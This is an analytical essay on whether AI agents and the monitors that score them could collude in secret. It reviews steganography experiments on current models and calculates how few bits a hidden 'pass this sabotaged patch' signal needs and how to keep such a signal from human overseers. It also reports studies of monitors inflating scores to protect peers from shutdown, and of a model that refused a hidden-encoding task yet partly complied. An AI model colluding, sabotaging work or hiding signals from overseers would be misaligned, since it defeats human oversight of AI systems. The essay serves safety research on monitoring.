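# Is steganographic capability the bottleneck for collusion between AI monitors and the agents they score?

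## What would a monitor and an agent need in order to collude?

An AI monitor scores the work of another AI system so that people do not have to read all of it. The system being scored is an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to plan a task, act on it with software tools and adjust to the results. The two collude when they cooperate against the purpose that people gave them, for example when a monitor knowingly passes an agent's sabotage. One view is that they cannot yet do this in secret because language models are poor at steganography, which means hiding information in a message that looks ordinary. The opposing view is that secret collusion takes very little steganography, or none.

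Suppose a software company has an agent fix bugs. For each bug, the agent submits a patch and a short note explaining it. A monitor, which may be a copy of the same model, a relative from the same family or another developer's product, reads both and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Patches with low scores go straight into the product. A few engineers act as the overseer, reviewing a random 5 of every 100 patches and comparing their judgement with the monitor's. Now suppose the agent occasionally puts a deliberate flaw in a patch, and the monitor gives those patches low scores but scores everything else correctly. Each bad patch has a 5 per cent chance of being sampled. With ten bad patches, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 40 per cent, and the engineers must still recognise the flaw.

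### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of steganography comes from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's people carry the letters and the warden reads them. He allows the letters because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forgery. Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* retells the story with prisoners named Alice and Bob and a warden named Willy, who puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he sees an encrypted letter. Alice therefore has to hide the existence of her secret message, and encryption would hide only its meaning.

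A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active warden also alters them to destroy any hidden message they might carry. Anderson's example of an active warden is an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines mathematically when a hidden message succeeds. A sender hides a payload *m* in a public message, and the receiver forms an estimate *m̂* of it. The hidden message succeeds if an adversary who reads the public text cannot detect it and the mutual information I(*m*; *m̂*) is greater than zero, which means that the receiver's estimate depends at least slightly on what the sender hid. The payload can be a single bit, such as the answer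 to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In the software company, the agent is Alice, the monitor is Bob and the overseer is the warden, but the two cases differ in important ways. Alice and Bob were partners before their arrest and could have agreed on a code. The agent and the monitor may never have communicated, and neither necessarily has anything to gain from the other. On the other hand, the warden could always stop delivering their letters, while the overseer has to deliver every patch to the monitor because the monitor's job is to read them.

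Some research papers describe the warden as a monitor, which can mislead readers. Motwani and colleagues have a "monitoring agent" eavesdrop on the other agents, and *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) uses "monitor" for the party that watches agents' messages from outside. If "the monitor" catches a hidden message in such a test, the warden has succeeded, but the result doesn't show whether Bob would cooperate. Here "monitor" always means the system that scores the agent, and "detector" means a model or statistical test that searches text for hidden content.

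### Hiding a message and hiding a train of thought

Papers on steganography in language models study three abilities that are easy to confuse. In hidden messaging, the sender already knows what it wants to convey and conceals it in other text. For example, an agent that knows its patch contains a flaw words the accompanying note so that it secretly signals the flaw. In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem in text that readers cannot follow but can see is strange, such as long division in private symbols. In steganographic reasoning, the model hides its working in text that looks ordinary, such as long division disguised as a paragraph about gardening.

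*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) separates hidden communication from hidden reasoning, but uses "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms. For collusion, it matters whether the encoded text is disguised as ordinary writing, because gibberish in a work log gives an engineer a reason to look closer.

Hidden messaging is most relevant to the software company, where the agent has a fact to pass on but doesn't need to hide any reasoning in what it writes. Steganographic reasoning would matter if the agent could plan its sabotage only by writing the plan out in a log that others read. This is much harder, because the agent has to disguise every intermediate step and still be able to use it. A model that can't do this might still be able to pass on a hidden "yes".

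### Seven conditions

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* summarizes the analysis by Motwani and colleagues under four headings: communication channels, monitoring, common knowledge and incentives. When an agent signals to its own monitor, collusion has seven requirements.

1. Both sides have a motive.
2. Each has some expectation that the other will cooperate.
3. Both read the signal in the same way.
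4. A channel runs from the agent to the monitor.
5. The agent sends the signal when it should and only then, and the monitor picks it up.
6. The monitor is lenient selectively, towards the signalled work and no other.
7. The overseer notices neither the signal nor the pattern in the scores.

"Motive" here describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and need not imply anything like human intent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "colluding" in the same way in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Motwani and colleagues show how a motive could come out of a badly specified objective. They split an agent's objective *J* into a main goal *g* and side conditions *h*, so that *J* = *g* + *h*, and compare regular behaviour, open collusion and secret collusion. Both kinds of collusion raise *g*, but only open collusion lowers *h*, because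 only open collusion brings a penalty. If honest work earns 5, collusion earns 8 and getting caught subtracts 4, then secret collusion yields 8, honest work 5 and open collusion 4. Motwani and colleagues present this ranking as following directly from their two assumptions, but the assumptions guarantee only that secret collusion comes first. Honest work beats open collusion only if the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 2, open collusion would yield 6 and beat honest work.

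That gives the agent a motive. The monitor's motive is harder to find, because a monitor rewarded only for accurate scores loses reward by cheating. It might gain if agents review one another's work and return favours, which *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) calls a reciprocal "boost ring" in automated review. It might also have picked up a protective tendency. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) summarises experiments on seven leading models, in some of which a model evaluated another that would be shut down if it scored too low. The models were not told to protect anyone, but the misconduct recorded included inflating the other model's score to keep it above the threshold. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found no significant difference when the party under evaluation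 was a human employee facing dismissal, so the behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to do harm than loyalty among AI systems. The overseer receives an inflated score in either case. But the evaluated models did nothing to obtain the favour, so these experiments are evidence only about the monitor's half of the first condition, not the agent's half or the second condition.

The second condition can be met to different degrees. In the strict case, cooperation rests on common knowledge, meaning that each party knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Motwani and colleagues note that weaker, probabilistic forms are often enough in practice. For example, if the agent gains 3 points when the monitor cooperates and loses 4 when the monitor reports it, signalling has a positive expected value whenever the agent thinks the chance of cooperation is above 4/7, or about 57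 per cent.

According to Motwani and colleagues, the third condition requires the sender and receiver to have the same set of possible messages and the same encoding and decoding rules, and to arrive at all of these without communicating. If their shared knowledge doesn't already contain a unique choice, they might infer one from repeated interactions or from focal points, which are options that stand out to both parties independently.

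Selective leniency creates the need for a signal. A monitor that passed everything would need no information from the agent, but the engineers could expose it by submitting a few patches with flaws they had planted. To avoid being caught this way, the monitor has to distinguish the agent's deliberate flaws from everyone else's.

### What makes a condition the bottleneck

Steganographic skill, as experiments measure it, covers the fifth condition and the part of the seventh that concerns the signal. Calling it the bottleneck implies that models lack the skill now, and that collusion would become possible if they gained it and nothing else changed. The second claim is counterfactual, and measuring the skill alone cannot establish it.

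Collusion requires all of the conditions, so one of them is the bottleneck only if it is the only one missing. If two are missing, neither is the bottleneck. Suppose the software company's agent can hide messages perfectly, but the monitor has no tendency to favour anyone. The monitor will decode "this patch contains a deliberate flaw" and report it.

If collusion requires steganographic skill and models lack it, they can't collude, whether or not that skill is the bottleneck. Proof of both points could therefore satisfy a company that cares only about today's monitor. The bottleneck claim matters for deciding what to watch next. If it is true, the danger begins when models acquire the skill, and steganography tests would give warning. If models also lack a motive to collude, they could acquire the skill without consequence. And if they can collude without a hidden signal, they could begin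 while they still fail the tests.

### An older dispute about collusion in general

People were arguing about whether capable AI systems would collude before there were tests of steganography, and the argument covered most of the seven conditions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, K. Eric Drexler argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He says collusion is easier when the parties are few and similar, communicate freely, interact repeatedly, don't need everyone to take part, and all know that these circumstances hold. Designers can instead use many different systems in adversarial roles, limit communication between them, make decisions one-off, and ensure that any scheme fails if a single party defects. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to build this way, since varied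 critics catch more errors. He was disputing the claim that collusion is inevitable, so he needed to show only that some designs prevent it, and he did not accept examples of bad designs as a rebuttal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied when Drexler later posted the argument online. He wrote that if twenty systems much smarter than their overseers would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect the overseers to set them against one another. Even systems with different goals can both gain from a deal, he argued, unless their goals are exact opposites, and each can predict the other's reasoning well enough to cooperate on condition that the other does. People cannot join such a deal because they cannot predict the systems in the same way. Yudkowsky granted that comparatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could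 do enough to protect the world from the stronger ones that would follow. Drexler answered that weak systems could do a great deal of engineering design, planning and security testing.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Present-day models plausibly belong to the weaker class about which Yudkowsky made his concession. But one agent and one monitor are a poor example of what Drexler was defending, because there are only two of them, they may be copies of the same model, and they interact over thousands of patches. When a commenter objected that copies would have no reason to betray each other, Drexler accepted that for some purposes a designer must treat several copies as a single source of information. The overseer still has two advantages. Collusion fails if either party is honest, and the agent can reach the monitor only through work that the engineers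 may read. The argument that models lack the skill to collude depends on the channel being this narrow.

### The argument from inability and the replies

The argument that steganographic skill is the bottleneck runs as follows.

1. To pass the agent's deliberate flaws and score everything else honestly, the monitor needs information from the agent.
2. The agent can send that information only in work that the overseer may read.
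3. Sending it unnoticed therefore takes steganographic skill.
4. Current models do not have enough of this skill.
5. The other conditions for collusion already hold.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that the monitor and the agent cannot collude now. The claim that steganographic capability is the bottleneck also needs premise 5. People who find the argument reassuring have little reason to defend that premise, because accepting it means accepting that the monitor is already willing to collude.

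The opposing camp has four replies.

1. The monitor needs very little information, perhaps one bit for each patch, so a model that cannot hide a sentence may still have all the skill it needs.
2. Shared expectations can replace an agreed code, because models with similar training may settle on the same sign independently.
3. The monitor may favour the agent's work with no hidden signal at all.
4. The skill will grow quickly with larger models and with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outcomes.

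The three replies are independent of one another. The claim about small messages challenges premise 4, because it implies that less skill is enough. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* assumes a version of this claim in its threat model, namely that a shared convention over phrasing, timing or the order of queries can carry the few bits that coordination requires. The claim about shared expectations is compatible with every step of the argument, but it removes a further obstacle to collusion that defenders of the argument might cite, the difficulty of agreeing on a code while the overseer is watching. Leniency without a signal would weaken the argument most, because it contradicts premise 1 and makes the skill unnecessary.

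Someone who accepts the forecast of rapid growth can also accept every premise of the inability argument, and would dispute only how long premise 4 will stay true. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) takes both positions, stating that current models lack consistent and robust abilities to collude and that the trend in capabilities suggests future risk.

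## How well can current models hide a message in ordinary text?

Experiments can test premise 4 of the inability argument, that current models are not skilled enough to signal unnoticed, more directly than the other premises. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a message and a code and ask it to hide the message in its answer to an everyday question. They then check whether a receiver can recover the message and whether a detector flags the text. The published results support premise 4 well when a model has to hide its reasoning or a long message, but poorly when the message is only a few bits.

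### The first systematic tests

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on component skills of steganography. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 92 per cent of the time. It succeeded 54 per cent of the time with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and never with AES, a modern encryption standard.

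Other tests looked for focal points by asking two copies of GPT-4 to make the same choice without communicating. The copies picked the same number about half the time. They named the same coding scheme in 40 per cent of trials at temperature 0, where output is nearly repeatable, and in 56 per cent at temperature 1, where it varies more. They agreed on a complicated, multi-step scheme in only 20 per cent of trials at temperature 0 and 16 per cent at temperature 1. When they had to write matching programs, one to encode and one to decode, they succeeded in 40 per cent of trials at temperature 0 and 22 per cent at temperature 1.

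These tests measured whether models could agree on a cipher, but ciphers don't make a message look ordinary. If the software company's agent and monitor agreed on a Caesar cipher, the agent's note would still look like gibberish to the engineers. In the test closest to collusion, GPT-4 had to coordinate with another model through hidden content while a detector read the exchange, and GPT-4 succeeded about 26 per cent of the time.

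Scores generally rose with model size, sometimes in sudden steps, and GPT-4 was far ahead of the older models. Motwani and colleagues concluded that models could not yet use advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with ordinary security practice would probably contain the risk. They also urged continued testing because of the jump in scores with GPT-4.

That conclusion applies only to "advanced" steganography, meaning methods that make a hidden message statistically hard or impossible to distinguish from normal text. These methods require abilities such as simulating the model's own word probabilities or storing long secret keys. Motwani and colleagues list these abilities in a table and mark none of them as necessary for the oldest kind of steganography, in which the sender alters an ordinary text and relies on the reader to miss the change. GPT-4's failures at the difficult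 techniques are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can hide something simple.

### Hiding a calculation

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that current models lack steganographic ability. It tested steganographic reasoning separately from the ability to hide a message the model already has. In the reasoning test, a model had to answer an everyday question while secretly working through a sum, a set of equations or a maze. A supplied code let it record its working at one symbol per sentence.

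The difficulty with such a test is showing that the hidden text did any of the work, since a model can solve many problems without writing anything down. Karpov adjusted the problems for each model until it solved about 90 per cent of them when it reasoned openly and about 30 per cent when it answered at once. He then kept only the problems on which open reasoning succeeded and an immediate answer failed. A trial counted as a success if, on the same problem,

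- the model's hidden answer was correct,
- a detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not flag the text,
- the model failed when it answered immediately, and
- the model failed when it wrote 400 full stops before answering.

The full stops are meaningless filler, but each one gives the model another round of computation before it answers. If filler helps as much as disguised reasoning does, the disguised text helps only by adding computation.

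Karpov ran this test on five models, with 50 trials for each of 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate never exceeded 0.11 and was zero in most combinations. He also compared hidden reasoning with filler by counting the problems a model solved in one condition and failed in the other. A correct answer counted as a win for hidden reasoning only if the detector found no open working in the text.

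| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

The result for the Claude models is so lopsided that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could easily produce GPT-5.4-mini's split of 11 to 14, so that result suggests that disguised reasoning gave the model no advantage, but not that it did harm. To check whether memorising the code was taking capacity away from the arithmetic, Karpov repeated the problems without the table that matched digits to letters, and filler still did better.

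Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, some produced the code without solving the problem, some refused, and some wrote text that decoded to nothing. No combination of model and problem type had both high accuracy and a low detection rate. Karpov concludes that developers do not yet need to guard against steganographic reasoning that a prompt alone can elicit.

This is reassuring for the software company only if the agent has to plan its sabotage in writing, because the agent can signal a flaw it already knows about without hidden calculation.

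### Hiding a known sequence

Karpov's other test removes most of the reasoning. The model answers a question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and encodes a regular sequence of numbers, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, in its answer at one digit per sentence. He ran more than 10,000 trials on 34 models from the Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. Wherever the developer allowed it, he switched off private reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. He excluded Google's Gemini models because he could not be sure that it was off.

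Many models scored close to zero at every length. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got the whole sequence right in 54 per cent of trials and 92 per cent of the individual digits right. With eight digits, the whole-sequence rate was again 54 per cent, but the share of correct digits fell to 79 per cent, then to 46 per cent at ten digits, 29 per cent at 16 and 12 per cent at 50. Opus 4.5 never got a whole sequence right at 16 digits or more. Karpov writes that no model did, although his table lists a whole-sequence rate for Grok Code Fast of 4 per cent at 16 digits and 1 per cent at 26.

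These totals mix sequences of one-digit numbers with sequences of two- and three-digit numbers, and the results for the two groups differ widely. On one-digit numbers alone, Opus 4.5 completed 77 per cent of the sequences four digits long and all of those eight digits long. Karpov therefore attributes most of the decline to the difficulty of composing longer numbers. Some of the failures may also be arithmetic mistakes, because the instructions gave only the start, end and step of each sequence and the model had to work out the members without any private reasoning. Such mistakes would not be evidence of how well the model hides a message.

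Newer models tended to do better. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.45 for Opus 4.1 and 0.55 for Opus 4.5, and from 0.09 for Claude Haiku 3 to 0.20 for Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.31, higher than both older versions of GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. Three Opus models and two Haiku models are weak evidence of a trend, and the GPT results show that a newer model can score lower for reasons unrelated to skill.

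The detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was little help. It read each answer together with the everyday question and looked for signs of a hidden code, but Karpov didn't tell it which code to look for. For the three leading models whose results he breaks down, it missed at least 88 per cent of the texts in every group. Opus 4.5 encoded one-digit numbers correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the detector flagged about 1 per cent of its texts. In the reasoning test, by contrast, the detector had caught most of the models that reached the right answer.

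### How much information eight digits carry

A perfect score on eight digits corresponds to a hidden message of at most about 26.6 bits, because each decimal digit has ten possible values and can carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. That would be enough to pick out one item from a list of 100 million.

The code could carry that much only if every string of eight digits were equally likely. In general, the information that reaches the receiver cannot exceed the uncertainty it started with:

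I(*m*; *m̂*) ≤ H(*m*) ≤ log₂ *N*

In all of Karpov's published examples, the sequence rises in equal steps. Only three such sequences consist of eight one-digit numbers: 0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9. For a receiver who knew this, there would be only *N* = 3 possible messages, and the uncertainty about the message beforehand, H(*m*), would be at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The receiver could learn no more than that from a perfectly encoded text.

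There are twelve evenly spaced rising sequences of four digits, so choosing one conveys about 3.6 bits. Fewer such sequences are possible with eight digits, so the eight-digit task carried less information than the four-digit task, which might be why Opus 4.5 did better on it. Once the model has begun a sequence that goes up by one each time, it can finish by counting.

The perfect score is still informative. Karpov could reshuffle the code between trials, so reciting a memorised string of letters would not work. Opus 4.5 had to control the openings of eight consecutive sentences while writing a sensible answer about coffee. This shows control over a channel that could hold up to 26.6 bits, but nobody has shown that the model can encode arbitrary digits in it.

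Karpov came closer to testing this in a preliminary screening, where models had to hide a ten-digit payload without doing any calculation. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each placed every digit correctly in all five trials under each of two versions of the code. If the digits were arbitrary, each text carried up to 33 bits. Ten trials per model is a small sample, however, and a model with a true success rate of about three in four would succeed in all ten one time in twenty.

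In the same screening, GPT-5.4 also did well with two denser codes based on wording, including one on which every other model Karpov tested failed. With two codes based on formatting, no model recovered even a tenth of the payload on average. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which code the researcher chose, and whether 1.6 bits or 33 bits matters depends on how much information the monitor needs.

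### Separating the sender from the receiver

Most studies report an end-to-end score, the share of trials in which the receiver returns the message the sender had to hide. This score does not show whether a trial failed because the sender failed to hide the message or because the receiver failed to find it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure by adding a program that knows the message and searches the text for it.

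Tailor and colleagues had three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each write 400 texts under each of six codes, 7,200 in all. The hidden messages were phrases of up to four words and 20 characters. Each model then tried to decode its own texts. The models were allowed to reason privately, unlike in Karpov's work, and the scores were much higher than his results might suggest. Gemini recovered 2,140 of its 2,400 phrases, or 89 per cent, while Claude recovered 59 per cent and GPT 53 per cent. The researchers drew all the phrases from a list of 412, so each carried at most 8.7 bits of information, less than its length suggests. The receiver didn't have the list to choose from.

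The program found 168 texts that contained the message even though the receiver had missed it. That is about 7 per cent of failed transmissions, and it is a minimum, because the program could detect only the patterns its designers had built in. An end-to-end score therefore understates how often the sender succeeds.

More surprisingly, 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, carried the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified, such as the lengths or first characters of words. To test whether such matches could occur by chance, Tailor and colleagues searched 1,500 texts for messages that those texts were not meant to carry and found none. The 706 texts are only limited evidence that the models invented the patterns, because several of the codes specified how to convert the message into symbols but not where in the text to put them, so the model had to choose. The researchers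 also added the extra search patterns after looking at the texts, and they caution that a recoverable message does not prove that the model chose the pattern deliberately.

The discovery still changed which model looked most worrying. Under the original checks, GPT-5.4-mini had the most verifiable encodings, at 49.4 per cent of its texts, and Gemini had the fewest, at 42.8 per cent. With the added patterns, Gemini's share rose to 71 per cent, well above the other two.

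End-to-end scores can also make models look better than they are. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 of Gemini's texts to change one letter of the hidden phrase. Gemini returned the edited phrase only four times and the original phrase 44 times. In one case, it answered "media molds us" after an edit had changed the hidden phrase to "meeia molds us", which suggests that it was correcting the result into plausible English. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text and not just guessing. A receiver that repairs errors will score well on English phrases even when the sender makes mistakes, but it could not repair errors in an arbitrary number.

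Scores are also inflated when a model doesn't hide the message at all. In a larger evaluation of six models and eight codes by Tailor and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recovered 9.3 per cent of its messages, but most of those appeared in the text in plain words.

The models differed far more as receivers than as senders. Tailor and colleagues gave all three the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, with messages encoded in word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. To find out why, the researchers took 72 texts with unspecified patterns and told the models where to look. Claude's recoveries rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Given the extracted symbols, GPT decoded all 72. Both models could do most of the decoding but lacked the ability to find the symbols.

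For the software company, this means the monitor's reading ability matters as much as the agent's writing ability. Buying the monitor from another developer wouldn't necessarily make the company safe. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the messages from 43 of the 45 Claude texts that followed the supplied code in the expected way, while Claude recovered 41.

The strongest evidence against premise 4 comes from the larger evaluation. One of its eight codes hid only four bits, using four choices between words of similar meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash conveyed the right four bits in all 400 of its texts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 99 per cent. Each model also acted as a detector and rated texts for suspiciousness from 0 to 10. Gemini rated its own encoded texts less suspicious than ordinary answers, with averages of 0.47 and 2.47. The ordinary answers responded to different questions, which may explain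 part of the gap, but the scores still would not have led an overseer to the encoded texts.

Other codes were easier to detect. Among Gemini's texts with unspecified patterns, the detector usually rated the encoded text more suspicious than an ordinary answer to the same question. For messages carried by word lengths, it did so in about 98 per cent of comparisons. Those texts contain a recoverable message, but they fail as steganography because they read strangely.

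### Help that an agent would not have

In all the tests that produced these scores, the researchers did much of the colluders' work. They told the sender what to hide, gave it a code, and told it that somebody would be looking for the message. Karpov's instructions also included worked examples. In the studies by Karpov and by Tailor and colleagues, the receiver was either a program written to read the code or a model that had the same description of the code as the sender.

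The software company's agent would get none of this help. It would have to decide that a signal was worthwhile, choose a code and rely on the monitor to read it the same way. The tests therefore measure the fifth of the seven conditions for collusion, reliable sending and receiving, but supply the third, a shared reading of the signal. Two models could score 100 per cent with a supplied code and still fail completely if they had never exchanged one.

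Because the models were given the code and examples, their failures are more informative than their successes. A model that cannot hide 16 digits with this help is unlikely to do so without it. These failures are the strongest evidence for the inability argument.

### Refusal and weak elicitation

That reasoning works only if the models were trying, because the scores alone don't distinguish a model that refuses to encode a message from one that can't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in Karpov's screening because it refused and returned empty answers, and he left it out of the reasoning test. GPT-5.2 refused in about 55 per cent of its counting trials.

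In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined the hidden task and then produced part of the code anyway. In one of these, it wrote that it could not help with hidden encoding, then placed six consecutive digits in order. Six trials are too few to show that the model can do this reliably, but they show that a response containing a refusal can still carry part of a hidden message.

Refusals belong under motive, the first condition for collusion. The requests in these tests openly told the model to conceal something from whoever was checking, and developers train models to refuse such requests. An agent that drifted into signalling because signalling earned it higher rewards would have no such request to refuse, so the training might not apply. Motwani and colleagues found that even GPT-4's refusals depended on circumstances. In a simulated investment firm, GPT-4 would not pass on inside information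 until it and the user had some knowledge in common that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked.

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, also lowers the scores. Karpov used only prompts, which he notes cannot reveal abilities that might emerge under further training. He also chose the codes himself and did not let models search for one that suited them. Better instructions might fix some basic failures. For example, under one code in the study by Tailor and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences to hold the message in 337 of 400 texts.

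Private reasoning is probably the largest of these influences, because hiding a message is much easier for a model that can draft, count and revise before it answers. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to measure its effect. Karpov switched it off to find out what a model can hide in text that others read. Tailor and colleagues left it on, which is closer to how companies run agents. However, the engineers at the software company might be able to read that reasoning, which would expose an agent that plans its hidden signal there in plain English.

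These studies also omit the most capable models on the market in October 2026. The newest models in Karpov's reasoning test are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Tailor and colleagues tested mainly small, inexpensive models from three developers. The most capable models could score higher because they are more skilled or lower because they refuse more often, and an end-to-end score alone would not separate these effects.

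## How many bits would have to pass between them?

A monitor can hide an agent's sabotage with a single decision, to pass a patch instead of flagging it, and the agent doesn't have to explain its plan to get that decision. The message can therefore be very short. But it also has to convince the monitor, and that can require a much more distinctive signal than its length suggests.

### The information in a pass-or-flag decision

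Information theory measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an answer before it arrives. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A yes-or-no answer that is nearly always no has an entropy far below 1 bit, because it is easy to predict.

Suppose exactly one of the software company's next 1,000 patches contains a deliberate flaw, and it could be any of them. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If each patch instead has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing such a flaw, the entropy is 0.0114 bits per patch, or 11.4 bits per 1,000 patches. The extra 1.4 bits come from uncertainty about the number of deliberate flaws. Even dictating the monitor's exact score on the scale from 0 to 10 would take the agent at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, per patch.

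*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* gives an example of a similarly small hidden payload, the identity of the agent that should win a given round. Identifying one of eight agents takes at most 3 bits.

### A short message can be unconvincing

Suppose the agent signals with a mark, some feature of its note that it always includes when the patch contains a deliberate flaw and otherwise leaves to chance. The mark is either present or absent, so it conveys at most one bit. How far the monitor should trust it depends on how often the same feature appears by accident:

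odds after seeing the mark = odds before × (share of intended cases with the mark ÷ share of ordinary cases with the mark)

The fraction in brackets measures the strength of the evidence, and its base-2 logarithm gives that strength in bits. If one patch in 1,000 has a deliberate flaw, the odds that a given patch has one start at 1 to 999.

| Ordinary notes with the mark | Evidential weight | Chance that a marked patch is intended |
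|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 91% |

A mark that appears by accident in 1 per cent of ordinary notes will turn up on about ten ordinary patches for every one the agent marks deliberately. To give the monitor 91 per cent confidence that a mark is deliberate, the agent needs one that appears by accident in only 0.01 per cent of ordinary notes. When such a mark appears, this one-bit message provides 13 bits of evidence. But the mark is nearly always absent, as expected, so it conveys only about 0.011 bits per patch on average.

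The agent's task may be easier than this example suggests. If the monitor overlooks a flaw, it will pass the patch without any collusion, so the signal matters only for patches that the monitor would otherwise flag. Suppose the monitor notices accidental flaws in 20 of every 1,000 patches, as well as the one deliberate flaw. It then has to pick one patch out of 21, which takes 4.4 bits. If a mark appears by accident in 1 per cent of patches, and is no more likely to appear in those with accidental flaws, the monitor can be 83 per cent confident that a marked patch is the deliberate one. A monitor that is better at finding flaws can therefore collude using a less distinctive signal.

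The same calculation applies to the finding that Gemini 3.5 Flash can reliably hide four bits. If the word choices that carry those bits are evenly balanced in ordinary writing, any particular four-bit pattern appears by accident in one note out of 16. A monitor that found the agreed pattern could be 44 per cent confident that the mark was deliberate if it looked only at the 21 flawed patches, but less than 2 per cent confident if it looked at all 1,000. Three such patterns would appear together by accident in only one note out of 4,096, so using all three as the mark would raise those figures to over 99 per cent and 80 per cent.

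### Rarity can help the overseer too

If the engineers know what the mark is, they can learn as much from it as the monitor can, but otherwise they can learn little from one note, because ordinary notes also contain rare features. If they check for 10,000 features, each of which appears in one ordinary note out of 10,000, they will find an average of one per ordinary note.

Counting features across many patches is more revealing. Suppose the agent submits 10,000 patches, ten of them with deliberate flaws and the mark. If the accident rate is 1 per cent, about 100 ordinary notes will also have the mark, give or take about 10, so the ten extra marks will not stand out. If the accident rate is 0.01 per cent, the engineers should expect one mark and will find about eleven. The probability of finding that many by accident is about one in 100 million, so the excess would stand out even if the engineers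 were checking 10,000 features. They would still need to have the right feature on their list and know how common it normally is.

The agent is therefore in the best position when the monitor can find the flaws itself, because the 1 per cent mark is then both fairly convincing and hard to notice. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) describes a similar gap between the hints a partner recognises and those an outside watcher punishes.

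### How much ordinary text can hold

The hidden capacity of text is much larger than any of these requirements. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that typical messages between agents can hide several bits per token, because a model usually has several plausible next tokens and the choice between them can carry information.

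*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes a scheme that uses nearly all of this capacity. Normally, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random. In this scheme, the secret message and a shared key determine the choice instead, while every token keeps its original probability. A receiver with the key can reconstruct the choices and recover the message. Such schemes are called "provably secure" because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish their output from the model's normal output.

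The researchers hid random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts from each of three models. The texts held an average of 5.93 bits per token with GPT-2, 4.70 with OPT-1.3b and 3.57 with Llama-2-7b. These figures are almost equal to the entropy of the models' choices, which is the theoretical limit. Detectors trained on thousands of examples identified the texts with 47.7 to 52.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and three human judges did no better than the detectors.

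At the Llama rate, three tokens could hold ten bits. The agent's notes would probably hold fewer bits per token, because a note about a particular bug leaves less freedom than the open-ended web text in the experiment. Newer models also tend to be more certain of the next token, which *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) identifies as a limit on the payload. But even at a hundredth of the Llama rate, a 400-token note could hold 14 bits, slightly more than the evidential weight of the rarest mark in the table.

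The key also removes the conflict between convincing the monitor and avoiding detection by the overseer. With it, the monitor can recognise a pattern that would almost never occur by accident, while the same text looks like ordinary random variation to everyone else. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cites a construction by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that makes covert conversations computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, even to a passive auditor who knows the agents' private contexts.

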